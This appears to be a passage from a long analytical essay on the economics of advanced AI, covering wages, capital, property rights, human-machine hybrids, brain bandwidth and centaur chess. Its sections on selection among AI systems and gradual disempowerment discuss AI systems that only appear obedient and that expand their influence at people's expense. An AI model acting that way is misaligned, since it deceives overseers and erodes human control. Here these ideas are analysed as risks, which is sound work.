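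His argument uses a standard formula in which output is A·L<sup>a</sup>·K<sup>b</sup>·W<sup>c</sup>, where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to one. If labour and capital both grow g-fold and land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of g<sup>−c</sup>. How much this matters depends on c, which is also land's share of income. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the share of all natural resources at around 5% today in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If c is 0.05, even a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital lowers wages by only about 29%, and better technology could easily make up for that. (Land's share might rise as it became scarcer, which would make the fall larger.)

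Wages fall much further if the number of AI workers grows faster than the factories and roads they need. In the same formula, with a at 0.6 and b at 0.35, wages fall by about 86% if labour grows a thousandfold and capital only tenfold. Barnett thinks this could happen soon after AGI, because computing hardware is easier to expand than, for example, a railway network. But he also thinks AI might speed up construction and research enough to keep wages up for many years. He expects an eventual fall because technology can't improve forever, since growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity about 10<sup>129</sup> times. This argument is persuasive about the very distant future, but it does little to support a forecast for the next century.

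*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower the share again but raise average wages. This fits Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation helps workers at first, but it doesn't show how close we are to the point where automation stops helping them.

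### Living on capital

In Korinek and Suh's model, total income keeps growing when wages collapse, and the household that lost its wages gets all of it, because the model has only one household, which owns all the capital. The main reply to worries about wages is that people can live on what they own. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil say that full automation could push wages below subsistence but would still probably make most people much better off, because people also earn income from investments. They published the post on the website of their company, Mechanize, which works on automating jobs and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

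Someone with $100,000 in shares that return 5% receives $5,000 a year. If automation raised the return to 20%, they would receive $20,000, even if nobody would hire them. Someone without savings would receive no investment income at any rate of return.

Many people are in that second position. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is one of the worst assets for benefiting from automation. They expect the biggest gains to go to private AI companies in which ordinary savers can't invest.

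Trammell and Patel also think inequality would stop correcting itself. Until now, when rich people built more machines, workers became more valuable because someone had to operate them. Once machines operate themselves, the owners keep the gains. They measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that full automation might lead to something like 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and that the gap would keep widening if the rich saved more and earned more on their savings. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found the argument hard to follow because it combines many separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and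 who really pays a tax on capital.

Extreme inequality doesn't have to mean poverty. If output grew fiftyfold, a 1% tax on it would raise half as much as the whole economy produces today. Trammell and Patel point out that governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work, which makes redistribution easier. But owners could move their capital abroad, and higher returns would speed up the shift. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and puts all new money into one after the other raises its taxes. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return.

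People without capital would therefore depend on governments being willing and able to tax it, while owners would depend on others continuing to respect their ownership.

### Would property rights last?

The economic models assume that courts and contracts will keep working. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that economists usually expect AGI to change some numbers but not the structure of society, and that most of their models of AGI are therefore irrelevant or misleading. This criticism weakens the optimistic results more than the pessimistic ones, because if wages could collapse even while everyone obeyed the law, weaker laws would probably not help.

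A more capable party can also take what someone else has instead of trading for it. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare Restrepo's model to the argument that a vastly superior being would keep ants around because it has better uses for its time than doing their work. The same argument applies to people and ants today, but people still build houses on top of ants' nests, and the ants have no title to the land or anyone to enforce one.

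In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems with property of their own wouldn't kill or rob people, because this would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to them. If they took everything people owned, any one system's property might be taken next. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument that if AI systems had basic rights under private law, such as the right to own things and make contracts, humans and AI systems would both do better in the long run by trading than by fighting. They say that even with these rights, catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

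Assadi's argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they would gain by switching to another property system. In *The case for AI property rights*, he considers three alternatives. One superintelligent AI might own everything, leaving no other owners to alarm. Property might belong only to those with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or only to AI systems, simply because they are AI systems.

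The third possibility seems the hardest to rule out. Taking people's property would frighten other owners only if they thought the same rule could apply to them, and a rule that only humans can own nothing wouldn't threaten machines. The AXRP interview also discusses the British settlers in Tasmania, who generally respected one another's property while taking the land of Aboriginal Tasmanians. But an AI system that expected newer models to overtake it would have some reason to want property rights that also protect the obsolete, including humans. People might also lose most of their property but keep a small share of an enormous economy, which could be enough to live on.

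### Selection among AI systems

People might also lose control without anyone planning to take it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made an evolutionary argument for this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and restated it with colleagues in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

Natural selection can happen without genes, wherever things vary, copies resemble their originals, and some kinds get copied more than others. AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones that worked, and users abandon those that don't perform well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that selection applies to AI systems and often favours selfish characteristics, meaning those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, whatever the systems' goals. The paper's example is an AI system that helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder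 to understand. People then have less control over the result, even if everyone involved meant well.

Competition between companies could have the same effect. Suppose two banks use AI to approve loans. One has an employee check every decision, which takes a day, while the other lets the AI decide within seconds. If customers prefer the faster bank, it will grow, and the slower one will have to drop its checks or lose business. Every bank might end up without human checks, even if all their managers would have preferred to keep them.

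The main weakness of the argument is that people do most of the selecting. Farmers and breeders have selected dogs for thousands of years, producing an animal that mostly does as it is told. If developers withdraw AI systems that disobey or deceive their users, selection should favour obedience. The process would look more like natural selection if AI systems could copy themselves without permission.

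But developers can select only for what they can observe, so they are as likely to select a system that merely looks obedient as one that is. Even perfect obedience wouldn't save the bank employees' jobs, because the machine that replaced them would be doing what their employer wanted. The argument therefore better supports the prediction that people will hand over more and more decisions than the prediction that AI systems will turn against them.

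### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that many such decisions could add up. If current trends and incentives continue, they write, people could lose their influence over the main systems of society, with catastrophic results, even without hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A culture needs people to make its songs and stories and pass them on, so a set of ideas that ruined everyone who adopted it would have trouble spreading. If AI systems filled these roles, the institutions could carry on without people and would have less reason to take care of them. The changes could reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of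 its revenue from AI companies has a reason to write laws that suit those companies, which can then replace more workers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise argues that labour-replacing AI would weaken society's incentives to care about humans and entrench those who already hold power.

In Edhan and Hellman's model, workers' savings help pay for automation, so a company that replaces workers also shrinks a source of investment. Very fast automation could therefore undermine itself until the economy reaches what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, when savings from the income of machines and artificial labour are enough to pay for all further automation. After that, the economy no longer needs workers even as savers. The model doesn't show that people then lose control, since they may still own the machines.

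*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* considers a future in which humans live as rentiers, contributing little and taking the profits. It argues that ownership alone probably would not keep them in control. A reader's comment on Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds a historical argument. The US government can rule over a company as rich as Apple, but it also depends on people, who still do most of the economy's work. Groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem to be rare or nonexistent, according to the comment, which cites the European aristocracy.

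Pensioners are a partial exception, since they vote in large numbers and governments treat them with care. But most of them used to work, and they live among workers who expect to retire one day. Countries that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Some of these governments neglect or repress their citizens. Norway's doesn't, probably in part because the country was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the economic conditions that produced them, at least for some decades, and that their quality before the money arrives matters a great deal.

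Trammell and Patel reject the claim that democracy must end when labour stops being useful. They think people can have power because they are able to cause destruction, as well as because they are needed for production, and that many may have the first kind of power even if few have the second. But a system in which the public gets its share because anyone might release a virus does not sound stable, and Trammell and Patel want people to have enough of this power to get a say but not enough to devastate the world. They also mention the worry that a ruler with a robot army could suppress revolts without any popular support. Their proposal to spread the ownership of capital widely looks safer, but a government would have to do this while voters could still force it to act.

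*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power step by step. This is a weakness, because a gradual process gives people time to notice it, and early on they still have votes and property. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why nobody would stop it in time. The best explanation is that each step benefits whoever takes it, while the harm is spread over everyone else, as with pollution. Countries have reduced many kinds of pollution, but usually late, and with more success at home than across borders. Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable, and they call for research, regulation and international coordination to keep human influence strong.

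### Agreed limits

All of these arguments depend on unlimited competition, but societies often limit competition, for example by banning child labour and setting fishing quotas. They could also limit which jobs machines do, how fast automation spreads, or how capable AI systems are allowed to be.

Korinek and Suh looked at the first two. They use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people reserve for humans even though machines could do it, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. But if AI judges were clearly fairer than human judges, it would be hard to justify keeping the humans.

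They also calculated what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the scenario where machines can do everything within 20 years, the government doesn't need to act until year 14. From then on, wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost 100% of what it could have produced, so the temptation to break the limit grows every year. A country that kept to the limit while others did not would become poorer and weaker relative to them, so it might lose control while protecting its citizens' incomes.

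A lasting limit would therefore have to cover every country and company able to build advanced AI. They would need to agree on what to measure, detect cheating, and impose penalties that outweigh the gains from it. Computer chips are an obvious thing to count, because they are physical objects and outsiders can estimate roughly how many agents the world's chips could run, as Epoch AI did. But if developers keep getting more out of each chip, a fixed cap will restrict AI less each year, and the parties would have to keep tightening it.

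Punishing cheats could be even harder. Trammell and Patel discuss a similar problem with a global tax on capital. Today, other countries can punish a small tax haven without much harm to themselves. With full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and be able to threaten anyone who tried to punish it. An agreement on AI would have the same weakness, so it would be much easier to enforce before anyone had pulled far ahead. Trammell and Patel see some hope that AI could help monitor compliance and make promises credible.

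In 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and some developers made voluntary commitments. The calls suggest that these leaders don't think the pace of development is beyond their control. They also support part of the competition premise, because a company that could slow down without losing anything would not need its rivals to slow down too. But the calls and commitments are weak evidence that a lasting limit is achievable. A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, and if Korinek and Suh are right about how the costs grow, these commitments will become more expensive. If development is slowed but not limited, people will face the same machines later, and will be better placed only if they have used the time to spread the ownership of capital or strengthen their hold on government.

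## How much does a biological part hold a hybrid back?

If nobody manages to limit AI, people might still avoid being outcompeted by working as half of a human-machine hybrid, unless the biological half is a bottleneck. In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon raised this possibility by asking what a slow brain would do amid fast machinery.

In a hybrid, the brain might decide what the machinery is for. Whether that is enough to compete with machines depends on how much of the work has to pass through the brain, and a standard formula gives how much this slows the hybrid down.

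### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job brings smaller and smaller gains, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. Engineers write this as:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on steps a machine can speed up, s is how many times faster the machine does those steps, and S is how many times faster the whole job gets done. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

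Suppose a project takes one person 100 hours, and a machine that works 1,000 times faster can take over 95 of them, so p is 0.95 and s is 1,000. The machine finishes its part in 5.7 minutes, but the person's part still takes five hours. S is therefore 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), which makes the hybrid about 19.6 times faster than a person alone. A wholly electronic rival does all 100 hours of work in six minutes, about 51 times faster than the hybrid. A faster machine would hardly help the hybrid, because the person's part would still take five hours and S could never exceed 20.

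What does help is giving the person less to do:

| Share of the work left to the person | Hybrid's speed compared with a person alone | Rival's speed compared with the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 201 times |
| 5% | 19.6 times | 51 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 2 times |

The thousandfold speed is only an illustration, but the rival's lead depends heavily on it. If machines were ten times faster than people, the rival would be only 1.45 times as fast as a hybrid with a 5% human share. A partnership that works well with today's machines may therefore not work well with much faster ones.

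The example also leaves out delays that affect both sides. Suppose five of the 100 hours are spent waiting for the result of an experiment, five on the person's work, and 90 on work the machine can do. The hybrid now needs about 10.1 hours and the rival about 5.1, so the rival is only twice as fast instead of 51 times as fast. A living brain would slow the hybrid very little in a drug trial, where most of the time is spent waiting to see what happens to patients, but it could be a severe handicap in defending a computer network against an automated attack.

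Accuracy also matters. A hybrid that gets a design right in five hours beats a rival that gets it wrong in six minutes. But if the rival can detect the error, it has time for about fifty more attempts before the hybrid finishes.

### Ways to avoid waiting for the person

In the example, the machine sits idle while the person works. It could instead start the next project while the person checks the last one, but if every project needs five hours of one person's time, that person can still finish only one every five hours. With fifty reviewers, each on their own project, the hybrid could match the rival's output, although each project would still take about five hours. This might suit a company that produces many separate things, but it wouldn't help in a race to finish one thing first.

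Letting the machine work ahead also weakens the person's control. If the person rejects a step after the machine has built on it, the later work may be wasted. If the machine has already sent a payment or published something, the rejection may come too late.

The person could also check less often. If they check one project in fifty and the machine checks the rest, the average human share falls from 5% to 0.1%, and the hybrid is half as fast as its rival. But mistakes that only a person would notice get through in the other 49. Ideally the machine would pick out the cases that need a person, but then it has to detect which cases are beyond its ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists accurate knowledge of one's own limits among the decisive advantages that people still have over AI, along with reliability on long tasks and the ability to handle genuinely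 new problems. If this is right, machines are weak at the skill that would make occasional checks safe. They may get better at it, but people who rarely step in may meanwhile lose the practice they need to do it well.

Finally, the person could stop doing the work and only set its goals. A goal that takes an hour to choose might take a machine a year to achieve, so the human share of the time would be close to zero. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In September the company said people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", according to Fortune (2026). That is a good deal more than setting goals, since someone has to understand a result to judge it.

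A person who only sets goals loses much of their understanding of how the work gets done, so they find it harder to tell which goals are realistic and whether the machine has met them or only appears to have. They also stop earning money from work and have to live on what they own. A hybrid of this kind is fast because it is almost entirely electronic. Only aligned AI or property rights would keep the person in charge, and either would already undermine the premise that humans must become cybernetic to avoid being outcompeted.

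### Is the link slow, or the brain?

Musk hopes that faster communication between people and machines might reduce the time the person's share takes. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him saying that the purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, is to create a high-bandwidth interface "such that we can be symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister think he is wrong about where the delay comes from. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second and would do so however good the connection was.

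A bit is the information needed to settle one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister ask how many different outcomes a person could bring about in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute, the pace recommended for lectures, produces about 13 bits per second.

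These figures may be low because fingers and tongues are slow. To find out, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks in which people take in information before they use it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so learning its arrangement takes 65 bits. In one recent world record, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be odd if their hands were much slower than their minds. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

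The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table gives about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses collect. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone.

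People are very bad at thinking about many things at once, which might otherwise get around the limit. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, even though considering them all at once would be a huge advantage. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* describes a standard experiment in which people respond to two signals in quick succession. The second response comes late, even when the two tasks use different senses and different movements. This suggests that the tasks queue at a central stage, where the brain chooses a response. A faster connection to the outside would not remove a queue there.

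The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit on the brain, but he also said that its cause is unknown. Until the cause is known, it is hard to say whether an implant could ever remove the limit.

### Replies to the 10-bit estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body. In 2025, he and a colleague, Pruszynski, published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

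Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, estimates the size of the omission. It takes 14 groups of joints, such as the shoulders and knees, allows each ten positions, and records them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes about 465 bits per second. This is probably too high, just as counting the keys on a keyboard exaggerates the information in typing. A knee that was straight a tenth of a second ago is very likely still nearly straight, so each new reading adds little information. Still, walking across a crowded room must require much more than 10 bits per second of control, so the objection to the title figure as a measure of everything the brain does seems right.

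But it doesn't help Musk much, because he wants to give machines people's thoughts, not data about their body movements. Sauerbrei also accepted Zheng and Meister's argument about conscious tasks. Even Paradromics says that the mind's slowness compared with the body seems to undermine the idea that input and output are what limit people.

A better hope for Musk is that the brain contains a fast stream of plans and ideas that never reaches the hands or mouth. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that existing estimates can't rule this out because they come from people acting through natural bodies. How large such a stream might be is an open question, but Jiang gives one indirect reason to doubt that it is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because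 every brain has to coordinate with muscles that work at similar speeds. A mind that evolved to run a body may have had no use for plans that arrive much faster than the body can carry them out. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people can also think about things they don't intend to do.

An implant that decodes speech might pick up words the person is silently reading or has decided not to say, as well as words they are about to say. Jiang argues that only the person can choose which of these count as their own words. Software that predicts the intended word can save a lot of effort, so better implants should bring real gains. But the more an implant reads, the more the person has to confirm, and beyond some point confirming will be the slowest step.

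If this is right, Moravec and Chalmers located the bottleneck better than Musk did. But a person's contribution can still be valuable at a low bit rate, because bits measure how many possibilities a choice rules out, and ten bits are enough to pick one plan from about a thousand. Zheng and Meister note that a paralysed person could get a drink from a robot with two or three spoken words, as long as the robot can guess the most likely requests. A slow brain can direct a fast machine this way, provided the machine comes up with good options.

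People who want to remain partners in a hybrid might manage to make the choices, but they will struggle to check the machine's work, which is much more demanding. At 250 words a minute, a person needs nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word report, and a higher-bandwidth connection to the brain wouldn't let them understand it any sooner.

People also currently benefit from a world built for their speed. Zheng and Meister observe that roads and junctions suit creatures that think at 10 bits per second. Once people no longer drive, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that handle thousands of bits per second, and people would then have to stay off them. Similar redesigns could remove some of the delays that now slow electronic minds as much as hybrids.

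### Evidence from software work

Software is the best place to look for the bottleneck in practice, because AI has greatly sped up writing code, while people still do much of the rest of the job, including reviewing each proposed change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), a study of a company with a "2x" mandate for its use of AI, states the problem in its title. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code by other people.

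The 11.8% increase could mean that AI writes worse code, but reviewers may also trust AI code less, or ask for more changes because an AI system makes them immediately and without complaint. The increase is modest in any case, and most of the extra burden on reviewers probably comes from having much more code to review.

Many open-source projects deal with this by skipping review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at changes that people and AI tools had written together, and found that 79% of the accepted ones had received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did, which is the opposite of what happens when people work without AI. These projects have reduced the human share much as the bank did when it let AI approve loans by itself. The figures don't measure how much harm this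 did. A one-line correction to a hobby project may not need a second reader, but a change to a program that thousands of companies use does.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much the whole job speeds up when coding does. It combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use, and compares developers who took up AI tools with matched developers who had not. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete a programmer's lines, by 140% once programmers also had interactive agents, and by 180% once they had agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan reports that these developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total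 usage did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang conclude that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that it is hard to replace one with the other. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of human effort.

Amdahl's law gives a similar result. If 180% more commits means developers write code 2.8 times as fast, the law predicts 30% more releases when writing code makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even a tool that wrote all the code instantly would then raise releases by only about 56%, unless AI also took over some of the other work.

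The calculation assumes that commits measure useful work, though, and they may not. An agent might split the same work into more commits than a person would, or write a lot of code that nobody needs. In that case coding has sped up by less than 180%, and less of the gap between commits and releases is due to slow people. Some projects may also not have reached a release yet.

The benefit of AI tools also depends on who uses them. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, a study of about 160,000 developers found that less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. Fortune reports that a few people at OpenAI seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. People can learn new habits within months, so a gap that comes from inexperience should shrink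 even if users keep their biological brains.

Slow programmers probably explain little of the flat usage figures. People have limited time for apps, and a new app mostly takes time from others. A company with no human staff would face the same limit, so this part of the gap would give it no advantage over a hybrid.

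## Do people add anything when they work with capable AI?

Even if a living brain slows a hybrid down, the hybrid could still beat a machine working alone if the person improved the work. To test this, researchers need to score the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Studies of AI at work, such as the one of GitHub developers, often don't score the machine alone, so they can show whether AI helps people but not whether people help the AI.

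### Centaur chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then devised "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves) but makes the final choice of move. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and they drew the match 3–3. Chess players later called teams of a human and an engine "centaurs", after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature.

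Both players in León had an engine, so the match couldn't show whether a centaur was stronger than an engine alone. An online tournament in 2005 was a better test, because its "freestyle" rules allowed any mixture of people and computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs with three computers, won the tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters. Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, while a grandmaster's is usually above 2500. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, entered in 16-processor and 32-processor versions, and neither got through the main tournament. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, only the larger version, which had some human help, ever had a chance of qualifying.

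Kasparov put the amateurs' success down to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes his conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process had outdone a strong computer, and also a strong player with a machine and a worse process. This was a lot to conclude from one tournament, and an entry running Hydra won the next one in the series. Still, the amateurs' advantage over the grandmasters was in deciding where the computers should spend their time, not in understanding chess, and an engine's designers could eventually program it to make those decisions itself.

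### When human help stopped improving engine play

Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares freestyle teams with engines by the quality of their moves rather than by their wins. Regan used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to evaluate 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked performances by the average size of their mistakes. Because Stockfish is itself an engine and rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, it would have underrated any good move whose value it couldn't detect, and those are the moves a person might have contributed. Still, if the teams had been far stronger than the engines, they would probably have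 done better on both measures.

Teams led by people kept winning chess tournaments for some years. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams and his helpers won a two-month event for 30 freestyle players. But in a 2017 event, an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third.

Correspondence chess gave people more time to contribute, because players can think about a move for days, and its rules allow engines. Leonardo Ljubičić, who won the 28th world correspondence championship, said that success came from feeding the computer more good ideas than one's opponent did. Players drew 87% of the games in that final, and Ljubičić won only four of his 16 (Washington Times, 2016).

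Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, analyses one of his games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Engines of the time favoured castling, which led to an ending with an extra pawn. Edwards realised that the extra pawn was useless, because his opponent could set up a blockade and hold the draw. He moved a rook instead, reached a different ending, and won. In a 2017 game, he surprised the Russian correspondence champion with a new move that he calls "human inspired and computer confirmed". It seemed to lose a piece, and an engine had to search deeply before its evaluation reflected the move's strength.

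Engines based on neural networks then made such discoveries very rare. Hans Berliner, the 5th correspondence champion, had finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his title with two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Edwards also had to give up some of his preferences. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he advised players to stop choosing inferior openings out of habit and said that his own beloved defence now risked losing. The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws, 10 wins and ten people sharing the title. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, a former world champion.

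The draws don't prove that people contribute nothing. The Spectator points out that engines also draw most of their games against each other unless organisers start them from lopsided positions. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so when engines hardly ever make mistakes, even a partner with deeper understanding has little to exploit. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says the engine doesn't do all the work, because people and engines research openings together. That may be true, but if the research no longer wins games, a player who just copies the engine's moves will do about as well.

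### Alexander's argument about timing

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, used chess to argue that merging with AI would not help people keep up. He wrote that teams of grandmasters and engines could beat engines alone for about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, but that the human now adds nothing. Other fields might have a similar period in which machines outdo people and hybrids outdo both, but he expects it to be over by the time a real merger is possible. A few eccentric rich people might merge with AI anyway, but they would still be only "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else."

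The chess record suggests that ten years is too short. Human-led teams were still winning freestyle events in 2014, and in 2017 Edwards was still finding moves that engines had missed, so about twenty years would be closer. The period could be shorter or longer in other fields. A fairly small community improved chess engines, while AI companies now spend far more on making their systems better at programming or research.

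Even with a perfect estimate for chess, we wouldn't know when a merger will become possible. Alexander uses "merger" to mean rewiring every part of the brain, which goes much deeper than a brain-computer interface. He compares an interface to having a calculator in your head instead of in your hand. If a merger is so difficult that only superhuman AI can work out how to do it, then it will come too late almost by definition, because machines that can redesign a brain probably no longer need its help. Alexander seems to have something like this in mind, since he imagines people merging after AI systems have solved the technical problems. The argument is weaker if human scientists could solve those problems first with AI's help.

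People don't have to merge with machines to benefit from the period in which hybrids win. The amateurs of 2005 used ordinary computers, as do most people who work with AI today. But once hybrids stop winning in a field, a closer connection to the machine won't restore their advantage unless it also improves the person's own contribution. Alexander's argument is therefore a problem for every form of partial symbiosis that relies on skill, with or without surgery.

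### How far chess resembles other work

According to the summary in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern Branwen similarly predicted that no useful combination of people and machines would last more than ten years, because the humans would soon be "only a liability". A commenter objected that games with limited options and full information tell us little about human activity as a whole. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have generalised from such games either. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes comfort from the 2005 tournament, but it doesn't make the pessimistic generalisation better justified.

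The rules of chess fix the goal, but a doctor may have to find out whether a patient would rather live longer or have less pain. Medical skill can't replace the patient's answer, so people contribute a preference that engines can't calculate. However, that preference comes from the patient, not the doctor, and an AI system could ask the patient directly.

Chess also has a clear score. An engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, while a company may wait years to find out whether a strategy worked, and even then may not know why. AI will probably take longer to overtake people where results are slow or ambiguous, so people should be able to help for longer in those areas. But it would also be harder to notice when they no longer help. Correspondence players learned to stop overruling their engines because overruling them lost games, whereas managers who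 overrule an AI that forecasts better than they do may never find out that it was a mistake.

A chess engine has complete information about the board, but at work people often have information that a machine lacks, such as what a colleague said at lunch or how a patient looked when describing a symptom. This information can help them improve on the decisions of a much more intelligent machine. They lose that advantage once someone records the information and gives it to the machine.

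People might refuse to be bound by a machine's verdict in court, however accurate it was, which could give human judges a role that doesn't depend on skill. Chess has no equivalent, because nobody has to accept a move as legitimate.

### Experiments that compare all three scores

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from experiments in many fields that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 results in total.

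Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put an average team at about the 74th percentile of people working alone. But the teams did worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the same assumption, an average team would be at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

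The averages conceal large differences:

| Kind of experiment | Team compared with the better partner (g) |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each works alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is uncertain, because it rests on only 34 results and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. But the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with a lot of routine work, so the person and the AI can each do the part they are better at. In most of the choice experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

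The last two rows of the table matter most for the future. Teams gained when the person was the stronger partner and lost when the AI was. As AI improves, more tasks will move from the third row to the fourth. If the pattern holds, people will keep doing better with AI than without it long after their involvement has started to make the AI's results worse.

Most of these experiments, however, tested AI systems much weaker than today's, often on narrow tasks in laboratories, and the results varied enormously. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out work that neither partner could do alone, where a team might be most valuable. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so the losses may have more to do with letting the person decide than with combining people and AI. A team that knew its AI was better could do as well as the AI by always accepting its answer, but then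 an employer would have no reason to pay the person.

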